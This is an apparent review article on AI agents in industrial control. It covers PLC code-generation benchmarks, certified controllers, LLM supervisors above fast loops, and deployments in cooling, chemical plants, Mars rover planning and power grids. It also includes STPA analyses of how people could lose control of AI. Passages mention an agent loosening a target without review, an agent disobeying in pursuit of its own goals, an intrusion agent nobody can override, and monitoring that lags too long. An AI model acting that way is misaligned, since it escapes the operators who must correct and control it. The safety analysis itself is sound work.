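| Expert review | Wrong, missing or unclear requirements | Details in long programs, especially when reviewers are tired |

Successful compilation is weak evidence that a control program will work correctly and safely. In PLCWorld, 44 per cent of the cases run with compiler-approved LLM4PLC programs ended in a failed task, a safety breach or both, compared with 40 per cent for AutoPLC programs.

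A model checker gives much stronger evidence when it reaches an answer. The checker verified Agents4PLC's properties for 11 of the 100 PLCWorld tasks, and those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases without any safety breaches. All three failures came from the X22 program. But the checker ran out of time on 69 tasks, and the 11 it finished were probably easier than average. Timers are a particular problem, and PLC code uses them constantly, for example to ignore a gauge reading that jumps for half a second. In a separate analysis by Tu and colleagues, their model checker reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties for the 32 programs that contained a common type of timer.

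Experts are most useful for checking the requirements. Besides the 43 defective tasks in the older benchmark, practitioners' comments led Kim and colleagues to revise 18 of their 100 task descriptions. An engineer who knew the receiver might have spotted the X22 mistake at once by reading the properties. More automatic checks would not have helped if the same agent had derived them from the same misreading, so at least one check should come from a person or system that interpreted the requirement independently.

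### Controllers that come with a certificate

For some designs, a proof can replace part of the testing. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides controller design among five agents. The first turns a request such as "settle within three seconds and reject disturbances strongly" into numbers. The second has a mathematical solver compute the controller, and the third tests it in 50 simulated runs and checks its response to disturbances of different frequencies. If a test fails, the fourth revises the numbers and the solver runs again. The fifth writes the finished controller as Python code.

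H-infinity control limits the worst effect that any disturbance can have. Let *w* be the disturbance and *z* the error it causes. A controller guarantees level γ if, for every disturbance with a finite total and starting with no error:

total of *z*² over time < γ² × total of *w*² over time

In the tank, *w* is how far the inflow departs from 2 cubic metres a minute, and *z* is how far the volume departs from 80. Nobody can test every possible *w*, but the guarantee follows if a certain matrix inequality has a solution. Suppose the plant's state *x* changes at the rate *Ax* + *Bu* + *Ew*, the error is *z* = *Cx* + *Du*, and the controller sets *u* = *Kx*. The solver looks for a positive definite matrix *P* and a matrix *Y* = *KP* such that:

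*M* + *M*ᵀ + (*EE*ᵀ + *N*ᵀ*N*)/γ ≺ 0, where *M* = *AP* + *BY* and *N* = *CP* + *DY*

The symbol ≺ 0 means that the matrix is negative definite, the matrix counterpart of a negative number. The tank has only one state, its volume, so *P* is an ordinary positive number. If the pump removes an extra *k* cubic metres a minute for each cubic metre of error, the inequality becomes:

1 + *P*² < 2*k*γ*P*

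The best choice is *P* = 1, which gives γ > 1/*k*. The pump rule has *k* = 0.5, so it guarantees any γ above 2. For example, if the inflow stays half a cubic metre a minute too low, the volume settles one cubic metre below 80, an error of twice the disturbance. A second inequality sets how quickly errors must shrink. A settling time of *T* requires a rate of at least 3.9/*T*, so the pump rule settles in about 7.8 minutes.

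Li and colleagues tried the method on 14 standard test plants with two to four state variables each. It stabilised all 14 and met its specifications within six rounds, while a single call to the solver stabilised 57 per cent. This comparison may overstate the agents' advantage, because the baselines may not have been set up well. A classical method called LQR stabilised only 64 per cent, although under mild conditions it stabilises any linear plant that this kind of feedback can stabilise.

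The certificate covers only the equations. If the pump stops, *u* no longer affects the volume and the guarantee no longer applies. The fourth agent can also loosen the target when the solver finds no solution. The certificate is then valid only for a weaker requirement than the engineer's request implied. If nobody reviews the change before the controller goes into use, the agent has made a decision that affects the system.

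### Agents that build factory simulations

Before building a factory, engineers often simulate it to decide how many machines, vehicles and workers it needs. In a discrete-event simulation, the program jumps from one event to the next, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, built a simulator for agents to operate and tested it on 18 tasks, ranging from a single machine to published production lines. In 93 of 108 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 built a model whose results closely matched those of a reference model, typically in about two minutes and for about a dollar.

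Across the main experiments, 36 of 243 attempts failed. Six ran out of their text allowance, and the other 30 produced models that ran normally but gave wrong answers. An automatic check that each model would build and run caught none of these 30. In 15 of them, the agent stopped two workstations for a break but left their operator booked as busy, which raised the operator's reported occupancy from 88 to 94 per cent. In nine others, the request said that demand had doubled, and the agent doubled a figure that already included the increase.

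Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then wrote eight checks on the models' behaviour, for example that no operator works at a stopped station. The checks flagged 16 of the 30 bad models and 21 of the 207 good ones. The researchers wrote the checks after seeing the failures, so the checks would probably miss new kinds of error more often.

They also had agents rebuild a published model of a welding workshop with 13 operators, overhead cranes and a robot. Three versions that agents programmed from scratch in Python agreed closely with each other, but were about 6 per cent slower than the experts' original. The discrepancy revealed that the original tied up the wrong crane during one operation. All nine agent-built models of the workshop were within half a per cent of the corrected original. Pernas-Álvarez was one of the experts who wrote the original model, and they had reviewed and published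 it without noticing the mistake.

This is a good reason to build important models twice, now that a second version costs between $2 and $50. But the two versions should come from separate sources, because an agent that builds a simulated plant and then tests its own PLC code on it could put the same misreading into both the plant and the code.

### Building and monitoring software

Writing code is only part of keeping a system running. *DevOps-Gym*, by Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), tests agents on more than 700 tasks from software projects written in Java and Go. The best combination of agent and model, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 52 per cent of tasks in building and configuring software, 21 per cent in monitoring, 24 per cent in fixing reported faults and 14 per cent in writing tests for those faults. No agent completed any task that required all four stages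 in sequence.

The models date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so the causes of failure are more informative than the scores. In the monitoring tasks, agents had to detect problems such as a slow memory leak in a running program. In 37 per cent of the failures they took a single reading instead of watching over time, and in 26 per cent they answered before finishing the diagnosis or without monitoring at all. Others sampled only every 10 to 60 seconds and missed short spikes.

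The same habits would be dangerous at a plant. An agent can't tell from a single reading of 82 on the tank's gauge whether the water is rising by 2 cubic metres a minute or falling. This is fairly easy to work around, because an ordinary program can calculate the rate of change from the readings and pass it to the agent. Build failures may be harder to fix. Tang and colleagues attribute 37 per cent of them to gaps in specialist knowledge, such as how a particular build tool behaves.

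PLC engineering involves even more of this specialist knowledge. Many PLCs and robots use their manufacturer's own language (Lu, Isaku and colleagues, 2025, *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems*), and models have few public examples of these languages to learn from.

### Old plants, missing documents and real equipment

Most of these benchmarks give the agent a clear description and let it start from scratch. In real plants, it would often have to work with an existing system that isn't clearly described. *Towards establishing formal verification and inductive code synthesis in the PLC domain* (2021) describes old PLC code as hard to understand and risky to change, and sometimes the source code no longer exists.

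In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) tried to recover such lost programs from recordings of a controller's inputs and outputs. A language model wrote a candidate program, a simulator ran it on the recorded inputs, and the model received any mismatches with the recorded outputs. The process allowed at most three checks. For 43 of 47 test programs, the recovered program reproduced the recording exactly. On new random inputs, the outputs matched 94 per cent of the time, but on inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour they matched only 83 per cent of the time, and one program fell from a perfect score to 13 per cent.

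Most of the errors were in parts of the program that the recording had never exercised. If the tank's pump hadn't failed during the recorded year, the log would not show the effect of a rule that closes the inlet at 85, and an agent would have no reason to write one. For 31 of the programs, Chang and Khan added a second recording that triggered rare behaviour, and the match on further inputs of that kind rose from 80 to 98 per cent. Making such a recording at a working plant could mean causing the faults that the missing code was meant to handle.

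Documents can also omit what every operator knows. Kersting and Benndorf demonstrated their agent on a real machine that sorts coloured metal discs. The agent had the signal list, the labels and the existing programs, but they still had to tell it where the magazines stood, which way the belt ran and in what order the discs passed the actuators. They have not yet measured how much the plant documents improve the agent's code.

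Commissioning is the largest omission. Lu and colleagues note that engineers often rewrite code beside the machine, frequently without access to a cloud-based model, because the machine behaves differently from the simulation. PLCWorld's simulated plants leave out contact forces and bending parts, and nobody has compared them with measurements from physical equipment. Tu and colleagues leave final acceptance to plant-specific tests and commissioning led by engineers. They quote a practitioner whose team finished all the PLC code for an urgent customer order in one day. The team was due to commission it on site later, so the time saving he reported was for code that had not yet run on the customer's equipment.

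## Agents that supervise running plants and machines

A program that supervises a running plant has less time for checks than one that writes code, because the plant keeps changing while the program computes its answer. Most research on language models in this role therefore puts a slow model above a fast controller that engineers have already shown to be stable.

### A slow model above a fast loop

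Du and Chan describe the language model as a function that turns information into settings. At the time of its *k*-th call, *t*ₖ, the model receives measurements and logs, *D*, and a context, *c*, which can include goals in ordinary language. It returns a set of parameters, θ:

θ(*t*ₖ) = Λ(*D*(*t*ₖ), *c*(*t*ₖ))

The parameters can be set points, limits, controller gains or a choice of operating mode. The inner loop computes the actuator command *u* from the plant's current state *x*, and keeps using the same parameters until the next call:

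*u*(*t*) = κ(*x*(*t*), θ(*t*ₖ)), for *t* from *t*ₖ to *t*ₖ₊₁

For the tank, θ could be the target volume, *s*. The PLC would compute the pump rate as 2 + 0.5 × (volume − *s*) every cycle, and the language model would occasionally change *s*.

Control engineers have long studied loops whose sensors and actuators communicate over unreliable networks. Du and Chan match the faults of a language model to the faults of such a network:

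| Fault in the language model | Network equivalent | Effect on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| The answer takes time | Delay | The new target is based on an old volume |
| The call fails or times out | Lost packet | The PLC keeps the old target |
| The model can output only certain values | Rounding | The target moves in steps |
| The answer is plausible but wrong | Bounded disturbance | The PLC steers towards the wrong volume |

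A wrong answer needs different treatment from a lost one because the PLC acts on it. Du and Chan write the model's output as the ideal parameters plus an error, θ = θ\* + δ, and assume that large errors are rare:

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

The probability of an error larger than ε is at most β(ε). They also assume that changing the parameters by one unit changes the command by at most *L* units, so the error in the command is at most *L*‖δ‖. For the pump rule, *L* is 0.5.

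The inner loop also has to be input-to-state stable, which means that a bounded disturbance can push the plant only a bounded distance off course. The tank meets this condition. With an inflow of 2 cubic metres a minute and a pump that can deliver the commanded rates, the volume after *t* minutes satisfies:

|volume − 80| ≤ |starting volume − 80| × e^(−*t*/2) + largest |δ|

The first term fades, leaving only the second. If the model sets a target of 83 instead of 80, the volume settles at 83. If the model sets a target of 95, the PLC stops the pump, and the water passes the safe limit of 90 five minutes later.

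### How far the tank drifts between calls

Suppose the wrapper calls the language model every 2 minutes and each answer takes half a minute. The pump fails with the inlet fully open, just after the model has received a reading. The next reading comes 2 minutes later and the answer half a minute after that. By then the volume of water has grown by 2 cubic metres a minute for 2.5 minutes, from 80 to 85 cubic metres, before any correction starts.

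If *r* is the net inflow, *T* the time between calls, τ the time an answer takes and *m* the number of calls that fail in a row, the worst-case rise is:

rise = *r* × ((*m* + 1) × *T* + τ)

One failed call raises the figure from 5 to 9 cubic metres. The inlet valve takes a minute to close and lets in one more cubic metre as it does, which brings the volume to exactly 90. A second failed call takes the volume past the limit. The correction must also order the inlet to close rather than set a new target for the pump.

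More frequent calls would reduce the rise, but not below *r* × τ. The model also shouldn't use them to keep adjusting the target, because a supervisor has to be at least five times slower than the inner loop.

Du and Chan suggest borrowing from event-triggered control, in which a measurement rather than a clock triggers the next action. An ordinary program could monitor the gauge and call the model whenever the volume changed by 1 cubic metre. After a pump failure, the program would call the model within half a minute and get an answer half a minute later, when the volume had risen by only 2 cubic metres. A smaller model on a computer at the plant could shorten the delay further but would probably be less capable.

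### Why the stability result is a template

The system stays stable only within a margin, which grows with the size of the model's errors and the time between calls. Du and Chan call this result a template because each real system would need its own inner loop, β and call times, of which β is the hardest to supply.

A language model can assign as high a probability to a wrong answer as to a right one, so its output probabilities don't reveal its error rate. Engineers could estimate β from trials, but the estimate would hold only under similar conditions. Du and Chan consider finding such a bound the most important open theoretical problem in the field.

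Even if β were known, it would limit the error of only one call. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong by more than 10 cubic metres and the model is called every 2 minutes, or 720 times a day, an error that large would occur about once every two weeks.

The assumption about *L* can fail too. It is reasonable when the model adjusts a number, but if the model chooses between "automatic" and "pump off", a one-word difference in its output changes the command completely. According to Du and Chan, researchers have barely analysed how stable a system is when a language model triggers such mode changes.

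For the tank, an engineer can avoid the problem by programming the PLC to reject any target outside the range from 75 to 85. This runtime filter keeps δ within 5 cubic metres whatever the language model writes, so the inequality above is guaranteed to hold as long as the pump works.

Du and Chan found that guarantees weaken as language models get closer to the actuators, from writing code that engineers verify before use to issuing commands directly. One group tested direct control by having versions of GPT-4o manage the climate of a greenhouse with live plants. Du and Chan see such tests mainly as a way to find out what models can do unaided, and describe the models' competence as real but uneven.

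### Cooling data centres and buildings

Plants that already let software make decisions mostly use a different kind of program, a controller trained on data to do one narrow task.

In 2016 Google introduced a system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres, and operators applied them by hand. The operators said that this took too much effort and asked whether the program could make the changes itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a later version that does. Every five minutes, the program takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards actions that it has little confidence in or that would break the safety limits, then picks the best of those that remain. The local control system checks the instructions against its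 own limits before carrying them out.

Operators can switch off AI control at any time, which returns the cooling system to its ordinary rules. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 per cent. Google measured this against the data centres' past performance, so other changes could account for part of the gain.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could be a form of predictive control. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), many of whom work at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, provide some evidence that it is reinforcement learning. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, they describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

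They tested their program with Trane, which supplies building controls, at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The program chose settings for the chillers, pumps and cooling towers every five minutes. It generated about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings that met 59 limits, then removed any that it predicted would break one of 24 further limits on the plant's behaviour, such as a maximum water temperature.

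The program and Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The program used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the complex. This comparison is better evidence than Google's before-and-after one. The savings were smaller in hot weather, when the equipment ran near full capacity and the program had fewer choices. At one site, the program and Trane's controller both broke some of the 24 limits, about equally often.

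The building's own control system could alter an unsafe command or go back to its usual rules. Writing down the limits was difficult because facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list every limit in advance. Some of their limits conflicted and left the program with no permitted action.

The plants' old records were also of limited use as training data, because Trane's controller always responded to the same conditions in the same way. The records therefore contained little information about what other settings would do, and neural networks trained on them could predict energy use well while ignoring the settings. A year of records from the pump rule would have the same defect, because the pump would never have run at 3 cubic metres a minute with the volume at 80. Luo and colleagues therefore favoured data from the days when their program controlled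 the plants, and checked that its predictions responded to each setting as engineers expected.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists similar projects, including cooling at telecommunications sites and climate control for a 15,000-square-metre building in northern Europe.

### Four years on a distillation column

The agent with the longest operating record runs at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes because conventional controllers had failed to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. A reinforcement-learning program now sets the valves directly.

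Yokogawa (2023), the supplier, reports that the program first ran the column for 35 consecutive days in early 2022. After a maintenance shutdown, it ran the column for most of the following year, through temperature changes of about 40°C, and ENEOS then formally adopted it. The column used 40 per cent less steam to maintain the liquid level than under manual control. By 2026 the program had run for more than four years without any problems caused by the model, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with Yokogawa's support. All these figures come from the supplier and its customer.

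ENEOS handed over control in stages. The program learned on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers reviewed its behaviour. For the next six months it only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted. The program's outputs met the three tests for a decision only after this stage ended. It still works within fixed limits, and the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active.

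Operators can stop the program and return to conventional control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that several operators phoned during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop it, when it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were unsure when to intervene, and in a faster plant a phone call might have taken too long.

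Four years without a failure is good evidence that a system is reliable in routine operation, but weak evidence about rare events. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, *T* years without one shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below 3/*T* a year. After four years, that upper limit is still one failure every 16 months, so the interlocks remain essential. ENEOS agrees, and its manager told a conference that the model "was never the only safety barrier".

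### Two drives on Mars

Anthropic's Claude, a general language model, planned two routes that the Perseverance rover drove on Mars, covering 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December (NASA JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach the rover, so people can't steer it directly. Human planners normally study images and send it a list of waypoints.

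Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains how Claude planned the drive. JPL's engineers gave it data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed overhead images, built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The rover's navigation system steered around obstacles between the waypoints. Du and Chan recommend this arrangement.

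Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the routes and made minor changes. For example, they divided the route through one narrow corridor more finely because ground-level photographs, which Claude had not received, showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly. Claude made no decision that affected the rover, since the engineers could refuse its plan. Any refusal had to come before transmission, because a later correction would have taken 20 minutes to arrive.

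The engineers estimate that this method will halve planning time. Neither account compares Claude's routes with human-planned routes over the same ground, and two successful drives are far too few to establish a failure rate.

### Power grids

Grid operators mostly use language models for work that surrounds control decisions. The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) coordinates the reliability of much of the western US grid. It receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Staff check each request because an error could leave the grid short of capacity.

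A group of language-model agents now helps with grid operations, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which supplies the agents, was writing about a conference panel in 2026. Each night, the agents analyse more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flag anomalies. Other agents answer questions about procedures and monitor critical outages.

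The agents advise, and human reviewers make the decisions. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan set out the same rule for the California ISO's earlier pilot. Khuhro reports how fast the agents are, but not how many faulty requests they miss. When the audience asked about missed events, part of the panel's answer was to keep people as a second line of defence. Automation bias could weaken that defence, because reviewers may look less carefully at requests the agents haven't flagged.

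Automatic control of the power grid has advanced slowly. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a program to control voltage on a small simulated network and tested it in tens of thousands of scenarios. In 2024, *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* still described practical use as "nascent".

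Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that a regional grid company in China launched a pilot in Xinchang County in June 2026, using reinforcement learning to help a local grid cope with growing solar generation. Elsewhere in Zhejiang, human dispatchers in Pinghu work with an assistant called Qihang. A dispatcher told China Daily (2025) that Qihang had cut the time they spent looking up information by 30 per cent.

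Utilities have several reasons for caution. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, lists confidential data that developers can't use for training, extreme events missing from a model's training data, and the need for results that obey physical laws. Khuhro describes a design from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that addresses the last of these by having an agent check its own recommendation with conventional grid-simulation software. Record-keeping is another obstacle. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

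### An agent that decides when to restart equipment

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to respond to cyberattacks without human approval. They built a software copy of a small industrial network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network, breaks into a supervisory computer, learns how it controls the PLCs and then tampers with a tank.

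Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of the data packets passing between parts of the network. It can't observe the attacker. It can reset one supervisory computer, one tank's process, everything, or nothing. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its login details and network address, which shuts the attacker out but can briefly interrupt the process.

The agent learned through reinforcement learning to minimise a total penalty. Each 30-second period adds 10 points for every tank the attacker has tampered with and up to 3.5 for every computer the attacker has entered. Resetting a computer adds 2 points and resetting a tank adds 3. Resetting a tank therefore lowers the expected penalty within one period if the probability of tampering is above 30 per cent. The same comparison of *p* × *L* with *H* applies to Kott's cyber-defence agent.

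To learn what attacks look like in the traffic, the researchers recorded 14 days of normal activity and staged attacks, divided into 40,000 periods. They measured only how traffic depends on the attacker's latest action, because measuring how it depends on the full state of the network and the agent's own actions would have required about 100 million periods. They used the results to build a fast simulation, in which training took about an hour.

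The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about how far the attack has progressed and updates them every period. Le and Stadler tested it on the software copy, in 20 runs of 50 minutes against each of three kinds of attacker: one that heads straight for a tank, one that explores first, and one that avoids recently reset equipment. It performed about as well as a comparison agent that could see everything the attacker did. Two simpler versions, which worked directly from recent packet counts, did worse.

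These results may not carry over to other attackers. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent updates its guesses using a model of the attacker's behavior. A real defender wouldn't have an accurate model. Le and Stadler tested only the three strategies used in training and did not study other networks or types of attack.

The agent also doesn't account for the state of the tanks, because packet counts don't include the water level and the penalty for a reset is 3 points whether a tank is nearly empty or nearly full. In the earlier example, restarting the PLC with the volume at 87 took the water past the safe limit. These penalties would give an agent no incentive to delay that restart. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety, and plan to add safety constraints when they test the method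 on industrial equipment.

No human operator took part in the tests, so nobody could override the agent. Pogorelec suggests a more cautious use of the same idea, in which a screen shows operators the probability that an attacker has broken into each computer. The operators could then check the water level before restarting anything.

### Narrow controllers and general agents

| System | Decision delegated | Published record | Who can override it |
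|---|---|---|---|
| Google cooling | Cooling settings every five minutes | Nine months | Operators, at any time |
| Trane buildings | Chiller plant settings every five minutes | Three months at each of two sites | The building's control system |
| ENEOS column | Positions of two valves | More than four years | Operators, limits and interlocks |
| Perseverance routes | None, since engineers approved each plan | Two drives | Engineers, before transmission |
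| California ISO agents | None, since reviewers decide | In production by 2026 | Reviewers |
| Intrusion response | When to reset computers and tanks | 60 test runs of the best version, in emulation | Nobody |

None of the systems in the table combines high intelligence with the authority to change a running plant. The cooling and distillation programs act without approval, but each does one kind of task with a fixed set of outputs, so none is highly intelligent. Claude and the California ISO's agents are much more versatile, but people approve their plans or make the final decisions. Companies may also use agents that they have not described publicly.

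Research prototypes go further. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites language-model agents that plan tasks for a modular production system and call its low-level controls. Du and Chan list many others in driving, robotics and industry, but report that most evaluations still rely on simulation and that almost none includes a proof of stability.

The success of the learned controllers is only limited evidence of what a language-model agent would do with the same authority. A valve controller has a measurable objective, and engineers can compare each of its outputs with a known safe range, but a language model's output can depend on the wording of a log entry.

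Even the narrow controllers changed during their trials. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day, and ENEOS installed a new version after the first 35 days. Their records show that a method of building, limiting and updating a controller worked, but not that one fixed program is reliable. A plant could still use ENEOS's method to try a language-model supervisor. The model could make recommendations for six months, then change one set point within fixed limits, with the old controller ready to take over.

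## How an agent's decision can lead to an accident

An engineer would want to know how a language-model supervisor's decisions could go wrong before letting it control even one set point. The traditional method is to list the parts that could break and trace what would follow. It works less well for agents, because an agent can cause an accident, such as flooding a tank, while doing exactly what its developers built it to do.

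### Accidents as failures of control

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Accidents happen when a system's controllers fail to keep it within safety constraints, such as a maximum volume of 90 cubic metres. A controller can be a PLC, an agent, an operator or a regulator. Each has a process model, which is the information it holds about whatever it controls. The pump rule's process model contains only the volume. An LLM agent's process model might include the information that the pump is running and that nobody is standing under the tank. If any of this information is false, the agent can give a dangerous command even if its reasoning is sound.

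System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this model to look for hazards in advance. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as an injury on the walkway under the tank, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a volume above 90.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback they get.
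3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that lead to a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Write scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might happen.

Engineers then turn the results into constraints, for example that the inlet must start to close within 4.5 minutes of a pump failure.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't give it when it should, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too briefly. The table shows all four for an agent that commands the tank's inlet valve, which takes a minute to open or close. The pump is off in every row.

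| Type | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Never closes the inlet after the pump fails at 80 | Volume reaches 90 in 5 minutes |
| Wrongly given | Opens the inlet during a pump repair, with the volume at 88 | Volume reaches 90 in a minute and a half |
| Wrong time | Orders the inlet to close 5 minutes after the pump fails at 80 | Volume reaches 91 |
| Too brief | Closes the inlet at 84 for ten minutes, but the repair takes 20 | Volume reaches 90 three minutes after the inlet starts to reopen |
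| Too long | Refills the tank from 60 and keeps the inlet open for 16 minutes instead of 10 | Volume reaches 92 before the valve starts to close |

Whether "open the inlet" is safe depends on the circumstances, so a list of permitted commands can't rule out these accidents. Closing the inlet can also be unsafe. If the pump supplied a sprinkler system, keeping the inlet closed for too long would leave the sprinklers dry, because the pump rule stops the pump at 76.

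Missing commands deserve as much attention as wrong ones. *AUDITA* (2026) sorted 42 public records of robot accidents, largely from US workplace safety agencies, by cause. Wrong commands caused 11 accidents, and omitted safeguards, such as failure to lock out a machine, caused another 11. In seven more, a machine started unexpectedly during maintenance. *AUDITA* models these seven as accidents in which every command was proper and the only breach was a missing command to halt before someone went in. The machines were conventional robots rather than LLM agents, but an engineer who reviewed only the commands an agent sent would miss accidents of this kind.

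### Controlling the agent as well as the tank

Barrett and colleagues used STPA to study how people could lose control of AI. They modelled a human controller overseeing a process that contains an AI, and looked for ways each part of the control loop could fail. They expect errors of timing and duration to be particularly hard to prevent, because an AI can act much faster than the person overseeing it.

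Many other scenarios involve people and organisations. An owner may recognise that an agent should be switched off but depend on it too much to do so. After a period without incidents, managers may relax the safeguards, mistaking luck for proof that they are unnecessary. Operators may overestimate an agent and give it a job beyond its abilities, or underestimate it and rely on safeguards meant for a weaker system. An agent might also disobey in pursuit of its own goals. Several such weaknesses can build up unnoticed until some event exposes them, and an investigation that deals only with that event leaves the weaknesses in place.

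The result is a set of prompts for engineers, with no estimate of how likely each scenario is. Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on a hypothetical system that monitors chats for bomb threats and found many of them applicable. They did not compare STPA with other methods and do not claim it finds every hazard.

The analysis also leaves out an AI that is itself the controller, an AI that advises a human controller, interactions between agents or between separate systems, the design and development phases, and malicious people. An agent that commands the tank's inlet is a controller, so the analysis covers only half of the problem. The tank needs two control loops, one in which the agent controls the water and one in which the operator controls the agent.

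The operator's commands can be unsafe in the same four ways. Suppose the agent is holding the inlet valve closed after a pump failure, and the valve reopens when it loses the agent's signal. If the operator switches the agent off at that moment, the tank starts filling again.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. They found that delay can make a sound control action useless. The published safeguards included monitoring that lagged by 30 minutes, and the water in the tank would reach the limit in a sixth of that time. They also found a named role with authority to expand an agent's deployment, but none with authority to reduce it. These are gaps in what companies publish, and a company may have filled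 them internally. A plant owner can avoid the gap in authority by deciding in advance who may take authority away from an agent.

### A goal that an unsafe plan can meet

An agent may get every command right by its own lights and still cause an accident if it has the wrong goal. Kaindl and Ferdigg regard this as a requirements problem, because the people who set the goal failed to specify what they wanted. They start from a formula that Ivan Jureta and colleagues published in 2008:

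*K*, *P* |~ *G*, *Q*, *A*

*K* stands for assumptions about the world, *G* for goals, *Q* for quality constraints and vaguer aims such as "cheap", and *A* for people's preferences. Given these, the task is to find *P*, a set of plans. The symbol |~ means that *K* and *P* together normally achieve everything to its right, although new information can overturn that conclusion. An earlier version required strict logical proof, which real projects rarely achieve.

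Suppose the tank agent's only goal is "minimise pumping cost". *K* includes the statements that the inlet brings in 2 cubic metres a minute and that the equipment works. One plan that meets the goal is to leave the pump off, which costs nothing but lets the tank overflow after ten minutes.

An engineer could add a quality constraint that the volume must never exceed 90. The agent can then close the inlet and leave the pump off, which again costs nothing but stops the water supply. If the engineer also requires the tank to accept all the incoming water, the agent has to pump 2 cubic metres a minute on average, but it can still choose the level. A pump uses less electricity when the tank is fuller, because it doesn't have to lift the water as far, so the agent keeps the volume at 89.

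This plan meets every stated requirement as long as the pump works. If the pump stops, the water reaches the limit in half a minute, but the inlet valve takes a minute to close. Even if the valve started to close the instant the pump failed, the volume would end up at exactly 90. The failure makes an assumption in *K* false, so the conclusion that the plan was safe no longer follows.

No one gave the agent the goal of keeping the volume at 89. In the formula, *G* contains only the goals of stakeholders, the people with an interest in the system. That is enough for agents like those in the substation, whose designers break stakeholders' goals down into goals for each agent beforehand. If the designers do this correctly, the agents' goals match the stakeholders'. But Kaindl and Ferdigg point out that an AI system may also create goals while it runs. They argue that the specification must include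 both the stakeholders' goals and the system's own, and require the two to stay aligned as the system's goals change.

They call for a formula that does this but don't supply one. It would presumably have to state that the agent's plans satisfy *G*, *Q* and *A* whatever goals it adopts. Engineers can't check an open-ended set of goals one at a time, so they may do better to restrict the plans, for instance by having the PLC reject targets above 85.

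A later paper, *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2020), explains why existing safety standards don't solve the problem. Functional safety deals mainly with functions that fail, but a system with the wrong goal can create a hazard even when all its functions work. Writing requirements in formal logic would make them less ambiguous but not complete, and requirements engineering has no general way to ensure completeness.

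The tank example doesn't require superintelligence, although both papers are about it. A model-predictive controller with the same cost function and limit would also let the volume rise towards 90. In *Smart Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) report that learned optimisers for networked devices often do well on their target metric while neglecting safety.

### A wrong picture of the plant

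An agent with a well-specified goal can still cause an accident if it is mistaken about the state of the plant. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how one such error can spread. A knock shifts a robot's camera, so an obstacle seems farther from the robot's path than it is. The robot's planner then chooses a route that passes too close to the obstacle. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, so the robot can no longer correct its estimate. A collision monitor that relies on the same estimate approves the route.

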